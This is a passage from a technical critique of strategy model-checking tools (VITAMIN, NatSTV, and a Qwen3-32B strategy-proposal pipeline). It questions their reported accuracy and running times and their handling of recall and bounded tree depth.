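A "false positive" is thus a proposal that VITAMIN rejected, not a wrong answer from the whole system. A "false negative" may even be a correct answer. Suppose the coalition can enforce its goal, but only with a strategy larger than k. The right NatATL answer is then "no", but the ATL check ignores k and gives "yes". Such an instance counts as an error whatever the language model does. It is a false negative if the model proposes nothing, and a false positive if the model proposes a strategy, which VITAMIN then rejects.

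At most 113 of the 1,411 instances can therefore be of this kind. On the other 1,298, ATL and NatATL give the same answer, since a true positive has a winning strategy and a true negative has none of any size. An ordinary ATL check would have correctly answered yes or no on all of them in polynomial time, without a language model. The language model contributes the short strategies for the positive instances. The accuracy figure does not show whether the model can detect that a bound is too small.

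### Is this faster than NatSTV?

Aruta and colleagues also compare the running times of their system with those of NatSTV:

| Tool | States | Coalition members | k | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| NatSTV | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12.4 |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 95.7 |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 312.5 |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timeout |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
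| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 |

The table does not support the paper's conclusion that its approach largely removes the bottleneck that affects NatSTV. The two tools have only two model sizes in common. With six states, NatSTV was almost 90 times faster, even though its bound was twice as large. With ten states, the new system was slightly faster, but its coalition and bound were smaller than NatSTV's.

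A bound of 100 is also weak evidence that a tool can solve large problems if the tool checks only a few proposed strategies. A larger k only makes those proposals easier to accept, since a winning strategy of size 5 passes with k = 100 just as it does with k = 5. A tool that tries every rule list, by contrast, has many more candidates to check as k grows. NatSTV doesn't take a bound as input and instead reports the size of the strategy it finds.

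The timeout at 14 states can't be a general limit of NatSTV either. In the election benchmark with five voters, NatSTV took about four minutes to build the model and under 13 seconds to find the voter's strategy. A version of this benchmark with chance has 15 states for one voter and 66,855 for five, according to Kamiński and colleagues. The 2026 comparison attributes NatSTV's slowness to a symbolic encoding, but NatSTV stores its states explicitly.

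The tools also solve different problems. NatSTV has to find strategies for agents that see only their own modules, which is NP-hard even without a size limit. In the language model's task, agents see whatever the labels reveal about the whole state, and they all move at once. Translating such a model into NatSTV's modules could make the problem harder or easier.

The new system's times also vary a lot between instances. Aruta and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them, and its parameters imply a mean of about 188 seconds and a standard deviation of about 126. With so much variation, four approximate times do not establish how running time grows with model size. Running VITAMIN's exhaustive search on the same instances, with the same bounds, would be a better comparison, because it would show how much time the proposals save on positive instances. The exhaustive search would still be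 necessary to establish a "no" that the ATL check cannot settle.

### What has anyone measured for recall?

Among these tools, only the VITAMIN modules accept rules with regular expressions. They unfold the model into a tree of histories, prune the branches that the strategy disallows, turn the result back into a model and run the CTL checker on it. They do this instead of building the product of the model and the rules' automata. Aruta and colleagues chose trees because they represent histories directly and are easier to inspect and debug. They limited the height to 5 because larger trees caused delays.

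A tree of height 5 is not enough for a correct answer in general. It covers the strategy of the soccer attacker, who scores after three steps, but the player who has to get a hidden ball out of one of four cells needs ten actions. Even for k = 1, the general guarantee requires a depth of four times the number of states, so height 5 is too low to guarantee a correct answer for any model with more than one state.

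CTL describes paths that never end, so the checker also has to make some assumption about the leaves of the tree. Every simple choice leads to errors:

| Assumption at a leaf | "Always" goals | "Eventually" goals |
|---|---|---|
| the last state repeats forever | wrong "yes" if a violation comes later | wrong "no" if success comes later |
| any claim about the next state is true | wrong "yes" if a violation comes later | always "yes" |
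| any claim about the next state is false | always "no" | wrong "no" if success comes later |

Suppose a clock runs through ten states. An agent has to press a button in the last state to prevent an alarm, and the button is available only there. For k = 1, the agent's only strategy is to idle, which sets off the alarm. The tree ends before the tenth state, so under either of the first two assumptions the tool wrongly reports that the agent can always avoid the alarm. The preliminary ATL check does not catch this error, because the agent could press the button with a larger strategy.

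The product of the model and the automata avoids this problem because it has no leaves.

The published pruning procedure has another flaw. A rule's condition describes a whole history and its action applies only at the end of that history, but the procedure enforces the action at every node along a matching path. For example, the robot's rule (`⊤*·a·⊤*·h`, right) means "once you have been in a, turn right in the hall". It matches the history h a h, so the procedure also makes the robot turn right at the first h. That removes the branch on which the robot visits a, even though the rule applies only after that visit.

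The time axis of the S4H plots runs to 8,000 seconds with recall, twice as far as without it. The tests again used three agents, formulas that the coalition cannot enforce, and models with up to 1,000 states. Models with many transitions took longer because their trees branch more. If each of 1,000 states led to all 1,000, even a tree four steps deep would have 10¹² leaves, far too many for the laptop's memory. Either the densest test models were much smaller, or the tool did not build their full trees.

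The S4H case study for recall is a warehouse with two robots and a third agent. Its transition matrix has five states, although the example plans mention states numbered up to 8. The rules with recall are described only in words. For example, one rule is to choose another conveyor belt if a package has been reassigned several times in the last three steps. The case study gives no running time.

The 2025 version of VITAMIN with budgets and degrees of truth also stops at height 5, although Aruta and colleagues themselves derive a much larger depth limit. Two drones on a grid of 16 positions can be arranged in 256 ways. For a model of that size, with k = 2 and a budget of 5 for one drone, their formula gives a depth limit of 393,216.

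The abstract of the NatSTV paper announces strategies with recall, but the paper defines and tests only memoryless ones. The strategies proposed by the language model are also memoryless. PSTV leaves out recall because model checking with perfect recall under partial observation is undecidable, but that reason would not apply to natural strategies of bounded size. Among these tools, therefore, only VITAMIN provides running times for recall, and they come from checks on shortened trees, which do not cover every play in full.
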